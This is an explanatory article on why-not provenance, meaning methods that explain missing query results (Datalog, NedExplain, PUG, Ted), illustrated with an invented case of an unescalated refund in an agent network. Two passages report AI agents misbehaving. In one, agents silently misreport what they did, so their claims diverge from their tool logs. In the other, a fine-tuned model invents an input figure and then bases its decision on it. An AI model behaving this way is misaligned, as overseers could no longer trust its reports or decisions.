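# Why-not provenance: explaining what a distributed automated system failed to do

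## What does it mean to ask a record why something did not happen?

Why-not provenance is a family of methods that use a system's records to explain why an expected result, message or action is absent. Database researchers developed the first such methods to explain why a query had not returned a row that its user expected. Others later extended the idea to workflows, which pass data through a series of programs, and to computer networks. Networks of AI agents raise similar questions. After a fraudulent payment, for example, an investigator may want to know why no agent that handled it flagged it, escalated it to a person or stopped it.

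In the art world, provenance is the history of who owned a work. Database researchers adapted the term to mean a record of how a result came about, from which inputs and through which steps (Glavic, 2021, *Data Provenance*). Herschel, Diestelkämper and Ben Lahmar, in *A survey on provenance*, apply it more broadly to any information about how a product was made. One of their examples is the 2013 European food scandal, when products labelled as containing beef turned out to contain horse meat. They treat the provenance of missing results as a separate branch, concerned with data that somebody expected to find. The expectation matters because almost everything is absent from any database. To ask a why-not question is to pick out one absent thing and ask what kept it from occurring.

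### Facts, rules and derivations

Glavic introduces the subject with a small database about coffee. One table lists students and another lists teachers, each with the number of cups the person drinks in a day. A row of a table is a tuple, and each tuple records one fact, such as that the student Aishe drinks two cups. A query asks for the names of all students and teachers who drink more than one. Without the columns that play no part, it takes two rules in Datalog, a query language based on logic:

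```
drinker(n) :- student(n, d), d > 1
drinker(n) :- teacher(n, d), d > 1
```

In a Datalog rule, the fact on the left holds whenever all the conditions on the right hold. The letters stand for any value, the comma means "and", and two rules with the same left-hand side are alternative ways to reach it. Substituting Aishe for n and 2 for d makes the student rule succeed. This is a derivation, which is one way of obtaining a result by applying a rule or step to inputs that satisfy its conditions. Peter has two derivations because the database contains a student called Peter who drinks three cups and a teacher called Peter who drinks two. If only one of these tuples were deleted, the name would remain in the result.

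Rules can use derived facts to derive more facts, so a result may depend on a long chain of derivations. Every chain starts with base tuples, which are facts that came from outside rather than from a rule, for instance because somebody typed them in.

### The closed-world assumption

The coffee database has no tuple for a student called Alice. Whether this means that no such student exists depends on whether we make the closed-world assumption, which Reiter (1977) named in *On Closed World Data Bases*. Under this assumption, anything that is not in the record and does not follow from it did not happen or is not true. For example, an airline database lists the flights that exist, so someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse concludes that it does not fly that route.

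Reiter also gives an example with four teachers, a to d, and a table showing that a and b teach student B. Taken literally, the table cannot be used to answer who does not teach B, because it contains no negative statements. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is c and d.

The convention of treating absent facts as false saves a lot of writing. In Glavic's example, a table with five columns of 64-bit integers could contain any of (2^64)^5 different rows, a 97-digit number, so nobody could list the absent ones. But as Reiter pointed out, the convention presumes complete knowledge of the subject. If nobody knows whether *a* teaches C, the table cannot leave the fact out, because that would amount to denying it. Complete knowledge is a demanding requirement for AI agents, whose logs may omit much of what they did.

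The assumption can even produce a contradiction. Suppose a record contains only the statement that one of two supervisors was at work, without saying which. Neither supervisor's presence follows from the record, so the assumption implies that both were absent, which contradicts the statement. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent database whose statements each have at most one positive conclusion. Datalog rules without negation meet this last condition.

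### One chain or every chain

A why question starts from something that happened and follows the chain of events that led to it. One tuple and one rule are enough to explain why Peter is in the coffee result. A full explanation of why the teacher Alice is missing has to rule out both the teacher rule and the student rule, since either could have produced her name. The teacher rule fails because it requires more than one cup and Alice drinks exactly one. The student rule fails because the student table has no Alice.

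Wu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Diagnosing Missing Events in Distributed Systems with Negative Provenance*, a 2014 paper that applied why-not questions to computer networks through a system called Y! (pronounced "Why not?"), describe the difference as one between existential and universal quantifiers. A present result and an absent one have these forms:

- The result is present if there is some derivation in which every condition holds.
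- The result is absent if in every possible derivation some condition fails.

An explanation of why something did not happen must therefore cover every route by which it could have happened, but it needs only one failed condition to rule out each route.

*PUG* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2018) uses an example of train connections between four cities. Its rule finds pairs of cities where a traveller can get from the first to the second with exactly one change of train, but not directly. New York to Seattle qualifies, with a change in either Washington or Chicago, and either route is enough to justify the result. Explaining why Seattle to New York does not qualify takes four failed derivations, one for each possible place to change, including Seattle and New York themselves. The derivation through Washington fails because the table has no train from Seattle to Washington and none from Washington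 to New York, though either missing train would be enough to make it fail.

The list has only four candidates because of the closed-world assumption. Lee and colleagues build their candidates from values that occur in the database or in the query. Without a limit like this, the traveller could have changed trains in any town. *First-Order Provenance Games* (2013) shows that, for any Datalog program without negation or recursion, every explanation of a missing fact ends at base tuples that are missing from the input.

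### How often the first symptom is an absence

To find out how common such problems are in practice, Wu and colleagues surveyed three mailing lists over the two months from 22 November 2013. They chose NANOG-user and Outages for network faults and misconfigurations, and floodlight-dev for software bugs. They classified the initial symptom in each post about diagnosis as positive (something bad happened) or negative (something good failed to happen).

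| Mailing list | Posts about diagnosis | First symptom an event | First symptom an absence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NANOG-user | 29 of 144 | 14 | 15 (52%) |
| floodlight-dev | 19 of 154 | 5 | 14 (74%) |
| Outages | 46 of 60 | 8 | 38 (83%) |

That makes 67 of 94 posts, or 71%. The Outages list raises the figure, as expected, since an outage means something has stopped working. On NANOG-user the split is about even. Wu and colleagues add that absences seemed harder to diagnose, with longer threads, more guesswork and more inconclusive endings, but they give no numbers.

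The survey gives some reason to expect that many faults in networks of AI agents will first appear as absences, since these agents also depend on messages from one another, and a message that was never sent leaves nothing to trace back from. The survey can't show how many faults will appear this way, because it counts only what people noticed and wrote about. People quickly notice a missing web page or route because they were trying to use it, but hardly anyone is waiting for a warning. When an agent fails to raise an alarm it should have raised, there may be no user to complain, so a count of complaints could miss these cases.

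*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) offers a closer comparison. It classifies bug reports from four software projects for running or building agents. Silent errors were the largest group of symptoms, with 108 reports: 56 for Codex, 33 for Gemini-CLI, 14 for CrewAI and 5 for LangChain. The agent's final response often doesn't reveal such an error, and the user may have to compare what the agent claims to have done with the log of its tool calls. These reports are evidence that agents fail in ways that are easy to overlook, but they don't measure how often agents failed to act, because an agent can also silently do the wrong thing and the study kept only reports that had drawn enough attention from other users.

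### A refund that nobody stopped

An invented example makes the logic concrete. A company has a network of software agents that handles refund requests and pays each one automatically unless the case goes to a person. Two rules govern whether it does:

```
flagged(c)  :- risk(c, s), s ≥ 0.8
escalate(c) :- large(c), flagged(c), on_duty(h)
```

A refund case goes to a person when it is large, has a flag, and someone is on duty. A case is large if the request is above 10,000, and it gets a flag if its risk score is at least 0.8. Case 17 is a request for 12,000, so it is large, but its risk score is 0.74 and nobody is on duty. The network therefore pays the refund without escalating the case.

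Real companies run similar arrangements. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment from August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. A language-model agent handled standard chats for some of the workers, who took over when an algorithm escalated a chat that seemed at risk of failing. Every chat of this kind had a designated human supervisor, so Taobao could identify who was on duty, which is not possible in the refund network.

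Two conditions failed for case 17, and either is enough to explain the absence. With a score of 0.74 there would have been no escalation even if the whole staff had been at work. With nobody on duty there would have been none at a score of 0.99. For the same reason, changing only one of them achieves nothing:

| Risk score of case 17 | On duty | Escalation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.74 | nobody | no |
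| 0.74 | somebody | no |
| 0.8 or more | nobody | no |
| 0.8 or more | somebody | yes |

The best answer therefore depends on what the person asking wants to do with it. Wu and colleagues discuss a rule A :- B, C, D in which B, C and D are all missing. For diagnosis, they report one sufficient reason, preferably the one that takes the fewest steps to explain. Someone who wants to make A appear needs to know that all three are missing. In case 17, Wu and colleagues would prefer the empty duty roster, a single base fact that nobody entered, to the missing flag, which takes another rule and a score to explain. That answer would be true, but if a manager acted on it by hiring night staff, the next case with a score of 0.74 would still be paid in the same way.

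The empty roster can also produce many failed derivations, because h can stand for anyone who might have been on duty. A staff list of three hundred names gives three hundred of them. Concluding that nobody was on duty also requires a closed-world reading of the table, in which anyone not recorded as on duty was not on duty. If a supervisor was at work but the roster software crashed before recording it, that conclusion is false, even though the escalation rule did fail because a tuple was missing.

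The network made no mistake by its own rules, which did not call for escalating case 17. An omission is an absent action that some rule, role or reasonable expectation called for, so finding one here requires a standard from outside the network, perhaps that a person should see every refund above 10,000. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own system. It can explain in detail how a program produced an absence, but only the operator can determine that the program should have done something else.

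### The same refund with a language model

In the second version of the example, a language model replaces the flagging rule and its threshold of 0.8. The model reads each case and decides whether to flag it, and the escalation rule stays the same. If the model does not flag case 17, an investigator can still establish that the flag is missing and that its absence was enough to prevent an escalation. The investigator cannot trace the explanation any further, because no written condition failed and nobody can list the inputs that would have produced a flag.

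It might be possible to infer a model's threshold for escalating by observing its choices. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tried this with eight models on decisions such as loan approval and content moderation. Each model was told how accurate a simple predictor was on similar cases, made its own prediction, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. In theory, the right threshold depends on how bad a wrong action is compared with an escalation. If it is four times as bad, the model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/4, or 75%.

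The thresholds they found, defined as the accuracy at which a model escalates half the time, varied widely. GPT-5-mini's was 53%, while that of GPT-5-nano, from the same family, was 91%. For two models the estimate was above 100%, which means they would tend to escalate even at 100% accuracy. Neither size nor family predicted a model's threshold. For several models the escalation rate did not fall steadily as accuracy rose, so a single number describes them only roughly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju conclude that only testing can reveal a model's threshold. Even a tested threshold describes a tendency over many cases, so it can't settle case 17 as the written rule does.

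Training can make a model follow a rule more closely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to write out the cost calculation before deciding, and it then chose correctly in nearly every test, even on a type of decision left out of the training. When they withheld the accuracy figure, its score fell to about 84%, because the model invented a figure and used it in the calculation. A model that does this could leave case 17 unflagged because of a number that appears in none of its inputs.

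## Which missing data, or which step, kept an answer out of a database query?

In the first version of the refund example, with its written threshold, escalation is an ordinary database query. One table holds the requests and their amounts, another holds the risk scores, and a third is the duty roster. A database could apply the two rules in five steps, which database researchers call operators:

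1. Join each request to its risk score.
2. Keep the rows with an amount above 10,000.
3. Keep the rows with a score of at least 0.8.
4. Join each remaining row to the people on duty.
5. Output the case numbers.

A join combines rows from two tables and normally drops any row without a match. Step 3 drops case 17, and step 4 would have dropped it anyway because the roster is empty.

*To Not Miss the Forest for the Trees* (Diestelkämper, Lee and colleagues, 2021) divides explanations of missing answers into three kinds. An instance-based explanation attributes the absence to missing data. A query-based explanation identifies the operators that kept the expected result from appearing. A refinement-based explanation is a rewritten query that returns the result. Anyone choosing a method must therefore guess whether the data or the query is at fault.

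### Rows that would have to be there

In 2008, Huang and colleagues published an instance-based algorithm that finds which insertions or updates to the source tables would make a given missing row appear in a query's result. For case 17, someone would have to raise the score to at least 0.8 and add a person to the roster. The algorithm proposes no updates to columns that users mark as trusted.

*Explaining Missing Answers to SPJUA Queries* (Herschel and Hernández, 2010) describes Artemis, a system that can explain several missing rows from several queries at once. Artemis starts with a pattern of source rows that would be enough to produce the missing result, with placeholders for unknown values. For case 17, the pattern is a request above 10,000, a score *s* of at least 0.8, and a person *h* on duty. Artemis adds these hypothetical rows to the real tables and runs the query over both, recording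 the conditions under which each output row would exist. It then discards the impossible combinations using a constraint solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all hold together.

In one example, a programmer wonders why Peter is missing from John's list of friends on a photo-sharing site. Artemis finds four explanations. Some require adding only a friendship between the two existing users, while others also require creating a new user called Peter. Adding the friendship can have a side effect, which is a change to the results that the programmer didn't want. Here, one of John's pictures would also appear among those the site shows to Peter.

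The number of explanations can grow quickly. For two missing rows on the same site in a toy database, Artemis produced 7 explanations for one row and 67 for the other, or 469 combinations. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, applied to each row separately, would have produced 25 and 396, or 9,900 combinations. Keeping only the Artemis explanations with the fewest side effects still left 52 combinations to read.

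An instance-based method finds both of the things that case 17 lacked, because every condition in the pattern has to hold. But Artemis only inserts rows and doesn't change existing ones. Case 17 already has a score, so Artemis would have to add a second one. If the database allows only one score per case, the solver should reject the second score, leaving no explanation.

Another limit is that these methods assume the query is correct. A manager who suspects that 0.8 is too strict will learn only that the score would have to be higher. The proposed change also isn't always sensible. Adding a supervisor to the roster makes sense if one was actually at work, or as a plan for the next night, but raising a score just to get a case past the filter would falsify the record.

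### The step that dropped the row

Query-based methods take the data as given and look for the fault in the query. *Why Not?* (Chapman and Jagadish, 2009) introduced the first of them, the Why-Not algorithm. It starts from compatible rows, which are source rows containing the values the user expected to see. It follows these rows through the query until it reaches an operator that has a descendant of them in its input but none in its output. The algorithm returns this operator, called the picky operator, as the explanation. The same idea works for workflows, in which a step may be a program whose logic is hidden.

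For case 17, the compatible rows are the request for 12,000 and the score of 0.74. Their combined row passes step 2 and disappears at step 3, so the picky operator is the filter on the score. This answer is correct but omits the empty duty roster, because no row from case 17 is left to trace at step 4. A manager who then lowered the threshold would need to ask a second why-not question to discover the roster.

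The database could have swapped steps 3 and 4, because the query returns the same cases either way. Case 17 would then have disappeared at the join with the roster, and the algorithm would have returned that join as the explanation without mentioning the score. In SQL, the standard language for database queries, users describe the result they want and leave the order of operations to the database. An explanation that depends on this order therefore depends on a choice that the user did not make and may not know about.

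### NedExplain and the order of operators

In *Query-Based Why-Not Provenance with NedExplain*, Bidoit, Herschel and Tzompanaki (2014) identified shortcomings in Chapman and Jagadish's Why-Not algorithm and proposed a replacement, NedExplain. One shortcoming is that Why-Not ignores a source row if it has already contributed to any result. Suppose a query returns pairs of cases and supervisors, and Ana, a supervisor on duty, has received case 16. If we ask why she did not also receive case 17, Why-Not ignores her row because it helped to produce the pair with case 16. NedExplain does not exclude such rows. It also uses a new formal definition of a query-based explanation, which generally yields more detailed results, and it can handle queries that compute totals or counts. In a comparison by Bidoit and colleagues, NedExplain was faster and more effective than Why-Not.

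NedExplain's explanations still depend on the order of operators, as its inventors showed later the same year in *Immutably Answering Why-Not Questions for Equivalent Conjunctive Queries*. Their example query lists planets no heavier than Earth together with the stars they orbit. The planet Kepler78b is missing from the result both because it has 1.7 times the mass of Earth and because its row contains no identifier for a star. Bidoit and colleagues compared three algorithms on two versions of the query that differ only in whether the join with the star table comes before or after the filter on mass. The third algorithm, Conseil, produces hybrid explanations, which combine changes to the data with picky operators.

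| Algorithm | Operators found when the join comes first | Operators found when the filter comes first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why-Not | join | filter |
| NedExplain | join | filter and join |
| Conseil | filter and join | filter |

The right answer in both columns is the filter and the join. Each algorithm gives different answers for the two versions, and Why-Not's answer is incomplete for both.

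### Explanations as polynomials

Bidoit and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Ted to remove the dependence on order. It forms combinations of source rows, one from each table, and keeps those that would produce the missing answer if the query imposed no conditions. It then checks the original rows in each combination against every condition in the query, early or late, instead of passing them through one operator after another.

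Ted writes the outcome as a polynomial, a sum of products. Each product contains all the operators that reject one combination, and that combination succeeds only if all of them are repaired. The products are alternatives, so repairing all the operators in any one of them is enough. For Kepler78b, only one combination fits the question, so the polynomial is a single product, *filter × join*.

In a real database the polynomial also shows how many combinations fail in the same way. For a test query on crime data, with the three relevant operators renamed A, B and C, Ted returned:

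```
8·C + 792·A·C + 952·B·C + 56,136·A·B·C
```

This polynomial summarises 57,888 combinations. C occurs in every product, so every repair must change it, and for eight combinations changing C alone is enough. On the same question, the Why-Not algorithm returned only A, and changing A alone is not enough for any combination. NedExplain returned B and C, which is sufficient, but B may not need changing.

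Because of the number of combinations, Ted's running time can grow in proportion to *N* to the power *k* for *k* tables with up to *N* rows each. *Efficiently and Effectively Answering Why-Not Questions based on Provenance Polynomials* (Bidoit, Herschel and Tzompanaki, 2015) presents a faster algorithm, Ted++, that computes the same polynomial.

Case 17 shows a different weakness. Each combination needs one row from every table, but the duty roster has no rows. With no combinations, the sum has no terms, so the polynomial contains neither the roster nor the threshold. This follows from the definition, so a faster algorithm would not fix it.

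A small change to the way the company stores its roster would make a big difference. Suppose the table listed all three hundred employees with a column for whether each was on duty, and the query kept only those marked "on". Each employee would then supply one combination, which both the score filter and the duty filter would reject:

```
300·(score filter × duty filter)
```

Nobody was on duty in either design, but only the second design has rows that record this. A query-based method needs such rows because it explains how the query treated existing data. For the original design, a hybrid method such as Conseil seems a better fit, since the problem with case 17 is partly a missing row and partly a strict threshold. A hybrid explanation could combine adding a person to the roster with changing the score filter.

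### Rewriting the query

Refinement methods also produce the changed query. ConQueR (Tran and Chan, 2010) takes a query, the data and a set of missing answers, and rewrites the query so that all the missing answers appear. *EFQ*, a later paper by Bidoit, Herschel and Tzompanaki, presents a platform that uses why-not polynomials to suggest rewrites automatically.

A rewrite for case 17 might lower the threshold to 0.74 and drop the requirement that somebody be on duty. It would return case 17, along with every other large case that scored 0.74 or more. Because the roster is still empty, the network would then escalate all of these cases with nobody on duty to receive them. The rewrite still satisfies the question, which was only why case 17 was missing from a list of escalated cases.

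Many rewrites can also express the same idea. Thresholds of 0.74, 0.7 and 0.5 would all let case 17 through, and differ only in which other cases they admit. Diestelkämper and colleagues argue that a developer would have to understand how all such rewrites compare before choosing one, so they prefer to report which operators need changing and leave the new values to the developer.

### Looking for combinations of steps

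Diestelkämper and colleagues propose using hypothetical rewrites of a query to find a query-based explanation. They call a rewrite a reparametrization if it changes the settings of operators without adding or removing any. A reparametrization can change a threshold, change the column that a filter reads, or make a join keep unmatched rows, but it can't replace a filter with a different kind of operator. It is successful if the missing answer appears in the result.

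Most successful reparametrizations change more than they need to, so the method keeps only the minimal ones. Let Δ(Q, Q′) be the set of operators whose settings differ between the original query Q and a changed query Q′, and let d measure the distance between two results. Then Q′ is at least as good as another successful query Q″ if both of these conditions hold:

```
Δ(Q, Q′) ⊆ Δ(Q, Q″)
d(result of Q, result of Q′) ≤ d(result of Q, result of Q″)
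```

The first condition favours changing fewer operators, and the second favours smaller side effects. A successful query is minimal if no other successful query ranks above it in this ordering, and the explanation is the set of operators it changes. When one query changes fewer operators but another has smaller side effects, neither ranks above the other, and the method can return both.

Their running example uses nested data, in which a field of a row can itself contain a table. Each person has two lists of cities, with a year for each city:

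| Person | First address list | Second address list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peter | New York 2010, Los Angeles 2019, Las Vegas 2017 | Los Angeles 2010, San Francisco 2018 |
| Sue | Los Angeles 2019, New York 2018 | Los Angeles 2019, New York 2018 |

The query unpacks the second list, keeps entries from 2019 onwards, and groups the people by city. It returns only Los Angeles, with Sue. An analyst who expected New York could change the year to 2018, which adds New York with Sue but also San Francisco with Peter. Or perhaps the analyst confused the two lists, and work addresses are in the first one. The New York entries in that list are also too old, so the query would have to unpack the first list and use an earlier year. This second repair changes two operators, but its only side effect is to add Peter to Los Angeles. Both repairs are minimal. An algorithm that only traces rows through the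 query as written would find the filter on the year but miss the possible confusion of the lists.

Finding every minimal reparametrization is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases, so Diestelkämper and colleagues use an approximate algorithm with four steps:

1. It works backwards from the missing answer to the source columns and values that could have produced it.
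2. It lists alternative columns that the query might have used instead, such as the other address list. A person or another program has to supply these alternatives.
3. It runs a modified query that marks rows instead of dropping them. If a row fails a filter, the algorithm records the failure and passes the row on to the next operator.
4. It collects the operators at which relevant rows failed and ranks the resulting sets.

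Step 3 would help with case 17. Its row would fail the score filter, be marked and continue to the join with the roster, where it would fail again. The explanation would include both the filter and the join, provided that the query matches cases to the roster on a shared column, such as the date. If the query instead pairs every case with every person on duty, the pairing has no parameters to change, so no reparametrization can produce the missing answer while the roster is empty. Diestelkämper and colleagues acknowledge that equivalent ways of writing a query can have different explanations. Even with a shared column, the implied repair is to change the join so that it keeps a case when nobody is on duty, whereas the sensible remedy would be to staff the roster.

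### Experiments on Spark

Diestelkämper and colleagues implemented the algorithm in Apache Spark, a system for processing large datasets on many computers, and tested it on 16 queries. Five used Twitter data, five used the DBLP catalogue of computer science publications, and six came from TPC-H, a standard benchmark about orders and customers. For comparison, they extended Chapman and Jagadish's algorithm to large and nested data. They also ran their own method without alternative columns to see how much those columns contributed.

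In seven of the queries, they had introduced errors on purpose, so they knew which operators a correct explanation should contain:

| Method | Explanations for all 16 queries | Correct explanation found, out of 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extended Why-Not algorithm | 12 | 1 |
| Reparametrization without alternative columns | 21 | 3 |
| Full reparametrization | 48 | 7 |

One of the seven closely resembles case 17. The query looked for unshipped orders, and the researchers changed the constants in its date and customer market segment filters. Both changes excluded the order they expected. The extended Why-Not algorithm found only the date filter, because the order had already disappeared when the trace reached the segment filter. Both versions of the new method returned the two filters together as their top explanation.

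In another query, the missing answer was a customer whose returned purchases had cost the company revenue. The extended Why-Not algorithm returned a join as the explanation. Changing that join would have made the customer appear, but with no lost revenue. The full method found the three operators that the researchers had altered, though it ranked this explanation last of four. It ranked the correct explanation first for two of the seven queries, second for three, third for one and fourth for one. Diestelkämper and colleagues note that the higher-ranked explanations usually share operators with the correct one, so a developer could start with those and repair the query gradually.

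Seven out of seven is a strong result, but the test suited the method because the planted errors were changes to operator settings, the kind of change it searches for. In the revenue query, the researchers had replaced a discount column with a tax column, and the alternatives they gave the algorithm listed those two columns as interchangeable. A developer with a real bug may not know which columns to list. The algorithm also misses some explanations by design, such as those in which a stricter filter would make the answer appear.

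Marking rows instead of dropping them slows a query down, because every later operator has to process rows it would normally never receive. On the Twitter and DBLP queries, finding explanations took between 2.4 and 78.2 times as long as running the original query. On TPC-H, the version without alternative columns took 3.9 to 10.1 times as long, and the full version took up to 105.2 times as long. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the data, from 100 to 500 gigabytes, though one complex query exceeded the two-hour limit on the larger datasets and a limitation in Spark restricted another to 100 gigabytes. This slowdown may be acceptable to someone investigating one missing result, but it would be hard to justify for every query a company runs.

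### Do these explanations help people?

Much of this research measures whether an algorithm finds the right operators and how long it takes, not whether it helps people debug faster. Chapman and Jagadish did run a user study, and found their tool useful for expert users. That is encouraging for database developers, who can start looking at the operator it returns. It is weaker evidence that the tool would help a manager or auditor investigating an unescalated refund, who may not know that the query has a join and could easily take the first picky operator for the whole explanation.

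For *Debugging Database Queries*, Gathani, Lim and Battle (2020) reviewed 112 papers and tools on query debugging and interviewed 20 people who work with databases. They found a wide gap between how people debug queries and the help that research and existing database systems offer. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common each debugging habit is, and the review covers many techniques besides why-not provenance. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that a more complete explanation is more useful until somebody has tested it with the people who would have to act on it.

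## How can presence and absence be explained together, and what does it cost?

Another line of work puts the data and the rules into a single graph, rather than looking for either missing data or the step that lost a row. It relies on negation, because the complement of any query Q returns exactly the rows that Q leaves out. So asking why a row is absent from Q is the same as asking why it is present in the complement of Q. A method that can explain the results of queries containing "not" can therefore also answer why-not questions.

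For the refund network, the complement takes one more Datalog rule, in which ¬ means "not":

```
not_escalated(c) :- case(c), ¬escalate(c)
```

The condition case(c) restricts the complement to recorded cases. Without it, the complement would contain every case number that anyone could make up.

The complement of a query is easy to get wrong. In *Towards Constraint-based Explanations for Answers and Non-Answers*, Glavic, Köhler and colleagues start with a query for cities with at least one outgoing train. They write its complement as a rule that looks for a city x and a value y with no train from x to y. Read as ordinary Datalog, that rule returns any city that has no train to at least one destination. In their data, New York would qualify because it has no train to Berlin, even though it has trains to Washington and Chicago. The complement has to negate the whole query, as the escalation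 rule above does. Otherwise a case would count as not escalated because one supervisor was off duty, even if another had taken it.

### An argument between two players

*First-Order Provenance Games* treats the evaluation of a query as a game. Player I claims that a row is in the result, player II disputes it, and whoever runs out of moves loses. Leaving out some formal moves, the game for case 17 could go like this:

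1. Player I claims that the network escalated case 17. To support the claim, player I must choose an instance of the escalation rule, which means naming a supervisor, and names Ana.
2. Player II challenges one condition of the rule, that Ana was on duty.
3. Player I needs a roster entry for Ana. There is none, so player I loses.

Player II has the same reply to any other name. Challenging the flag would also work, because the only score player I could produce is 0.74. Challenging the size of the refund would be a mistake, since 12,000 is above the limit.

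A program can solve the game by working backwards from the positions with no moves. A position is won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one the opponent wins. The explanation consists of the good moves and omits bad ones, such as the challenge to the refund's size, because they would let the opponent do better than necessary.

When a rule contains a negated condition, the players swap roles. Suppose the escalation rule also required that nobody had already cleared the case. Player II could then win by pointing to a record showing that somebody had cleared it. A result may therefore be missing because a fact is present, so the explanation can end at existing tuples as well as missing ones.

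### The graph for case 17

PUG, the system that Lee and colleagues built, produces a simpler graph that they prove equivalent to the game. It has nodes for facts, for derivations and for the conditions of each derivation, and it marks each node as a success or a failure. Suppose the risk table contains 200 different scores, alongside the 300 names on the staff list. If we treat the threshold as one more condition, the graph for escalate(17) looks like this from the top down:

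- The top node is the missing fact escalate(17).
- Below it are 300 failed derivations, one for each employee who might have been on duty.
- Each derivation leads only to its failed conditions, which are that the employee is on duty and that the case has a flag. The graph omits the condition on size because it held.
- The duty branch ends at a missing roster entry, such as on_duty(Ana).
- The flag branch leads to the missing fact flagged(17), and from there to 200 more failed derivations, one for each score. With 0.74, the score is in the table but fails the threshold. With 0.91, which belongs to another case, the score passes but case 17 does not have it. With 0.35, both conditions fail.

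The graph contains both the empty roster and the low score, whereas a search for a picky operator could stop at either one.

Each fact appears only once, so all 300 escalation derivations share the same flag branch, and there are 500 derivations in total. If the programmer had combined the two rules into one, each employee would pair with each score, and there would be 60,000 derivations. The size of an explanation therefore depends on how the programmer wrote the rules. Lee and colleagues rewrite some queries so that the graphs for why questions share more parts.

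### How fast the graph grows

If a rule has k variables that the question leaves open, and each can take any of d values, there are d^k ways to fill them in. When the result is missing, each of these is a failed derivation. With 1,000 values, one open variable gives 1,000 failed derivations, two give a million and three give a billion.

In *Approximate Summaries for Why and Why-not Provenance*, Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic (2020) describe an analyst who uses Airbnb data from Seattle to ask why no shared rooms were available in Queen Anne on 9 November 2016. In a sample of six listings and four availability records, combining the possible names, identifiers, property types, neighbourhoods and prices gives 6 × 6 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 2,160 failed derivations. The full dataset gives about 15 trillion. Most of these derivations are absurd. For example, the six names and six identifiers form 36 pairs, but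 only six of them belong to real listings.

The original method for provenance games builds the graph for every possible answer before looking at the question. To estimate its cost, Lee and colleagues timed just the listing of combinations on a table of scientific co-authors, with a limit of ten minutes:

| Variables in the rule | 100 rows | 1,000 rows | 10,000 rows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.04 seconds | 0.17 seconds | 14 seconds |
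| 3 | 0.29 seconds | 286 seconds | over the limit |
| 4 | 56 seconds | over the limit | over the limit |

The real cost would be higher, because the method also has to connect the nodes and solve the game.

PUG avoids most of this work by starting from the question. If we ask about case 17, it fixes c at 17 throughout the rules and drops any derivation unconnected to the missing fact. It then translates the task into SQL so an ordinary database can run it. In the co-author tests, the time to answer why questions grew roughly in proportion to the data, while the time for why-not questions grew with the square of the data, so ten times as many rows would take about a hundred times as long.

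### Which values count as candidates

Candidate values usually come from the database or the query, as in the earlier train example, because without a limit there could be infinitely many failed derivations. Even with this limit, if the train table had a column of prices, some derivations would use a price as the place where the traveller changes trains. PUG therefore lets the user choose a separate domain for each column.

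In case 17, if the candidates for h come from the roster's own column, there are none, because the roster is empty. The graph then has no derivations below escalate(17) and provides no explanation. If the candidates come from the whole database, they include refund amounts. Someone has to supply the staff list to get the 300 derivations above.

Any limit also hides some absences. In an example from *First-Order Provenance Games*, a result depends on the absence of every fact of the form E(a, z). The only value in the database is *a*, so the graph shows that E(a, a) is missing but omits E(a, b), even though adding E(a, b) would also have removed the result. Similarly, the graph for case 17 would omit a supervisor hired that morning if the staff list was a day old. It would also omit an AI agent that another agent had started without recording its name.

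### Sampling and summaries

The easiest way to shorten an explanation is to report a single failed derivation. Lee and colleagues argue that this would not satisfy the Airbnb analyst's manager, who would learn only that listing 8403 was not available for $130 on that day. A better answer from the sample data is that two apartments in Queen Anne have shared rooms but were unavailable that day, and the two houses in the west of the area have no shared rooms.

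Their alternative is to summarise the failed derivations using patterns. It has four steps:

1. Pick random values for each open variable and combine them into derivations, discarding any that belong to existing results. Few need discarding, since almost every random combination belongs to a missing result.
2. Compare pairs of derivations that failed on the same conditions. Where two derivations have the same value, keep it, and where they differ, put a placeholder.
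3. Use the sample to estimate what share of all failed derivations each pattern covers.
4. Choose a small set of patterns that together cover a large share and still contain specific values.

One such pattern is that every shared room in a Queen Anne apartment was unavailable at any price. Lee and colleagues report that it covers about 12.8% of the failed derivations in the full dataset. In the six-listing sample, it covers only 8 of the 2,160, because two real listings match it and there are four prices. Nearly all the other failed derivations in the sample concern listings that do not exist, so coverage is a doubtful guide to usefulness.

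The method handled questions with up to about 10^80 failed derivations. Without sampling, it could not answer a why-not question on even 1,000 driving licence records within 30 minutes. For most queries, ten patterns covered about 75% of the failed derivations for a why-not question and all the successful derivations for a why question. In two queries the researchers checked, sampling changed the quality scores by at most about 2%. For why-not questions, however, they could compare small samples only with a sample of 10,000, because nobody could compute the complete answer.

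A random sample is also likely to miss a rare derivation, which may be the one an investigator needs. For case 17, the informative derivation is the one with the actual score of 0.74, but it would be excluded altogether, because Lee and colleagues do not count a combination as a derivation if it violates a comparison such as s ≥ 0.8. A summary could therefore show that case 17 has no score of 0.8 or more, but not that its score was 0.74.

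### Explanations in terms of categories

With background knowledge, one general statement can replace many failed derivations. Glavic and colleagues use logical constraints, such as the rule that every German city is a European city. To explain why no direct train runs from Chicago to Berlin, their method generalises from Berlin to German cities and then to European cities, checking that Chicago has no direct train to any of them. It cannot generalise to all cities, because Chicago has a direct train to Seattle. Generalising the starting point as well gives the explanation that no direct trains run between North America and Europe.

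For case 17, the same approach could replace 300 derivations with the statement that no employee was on duty. Such a statement is true of every derivation it covers, but it may leave some derivations out, and somebody has to provide the categories.

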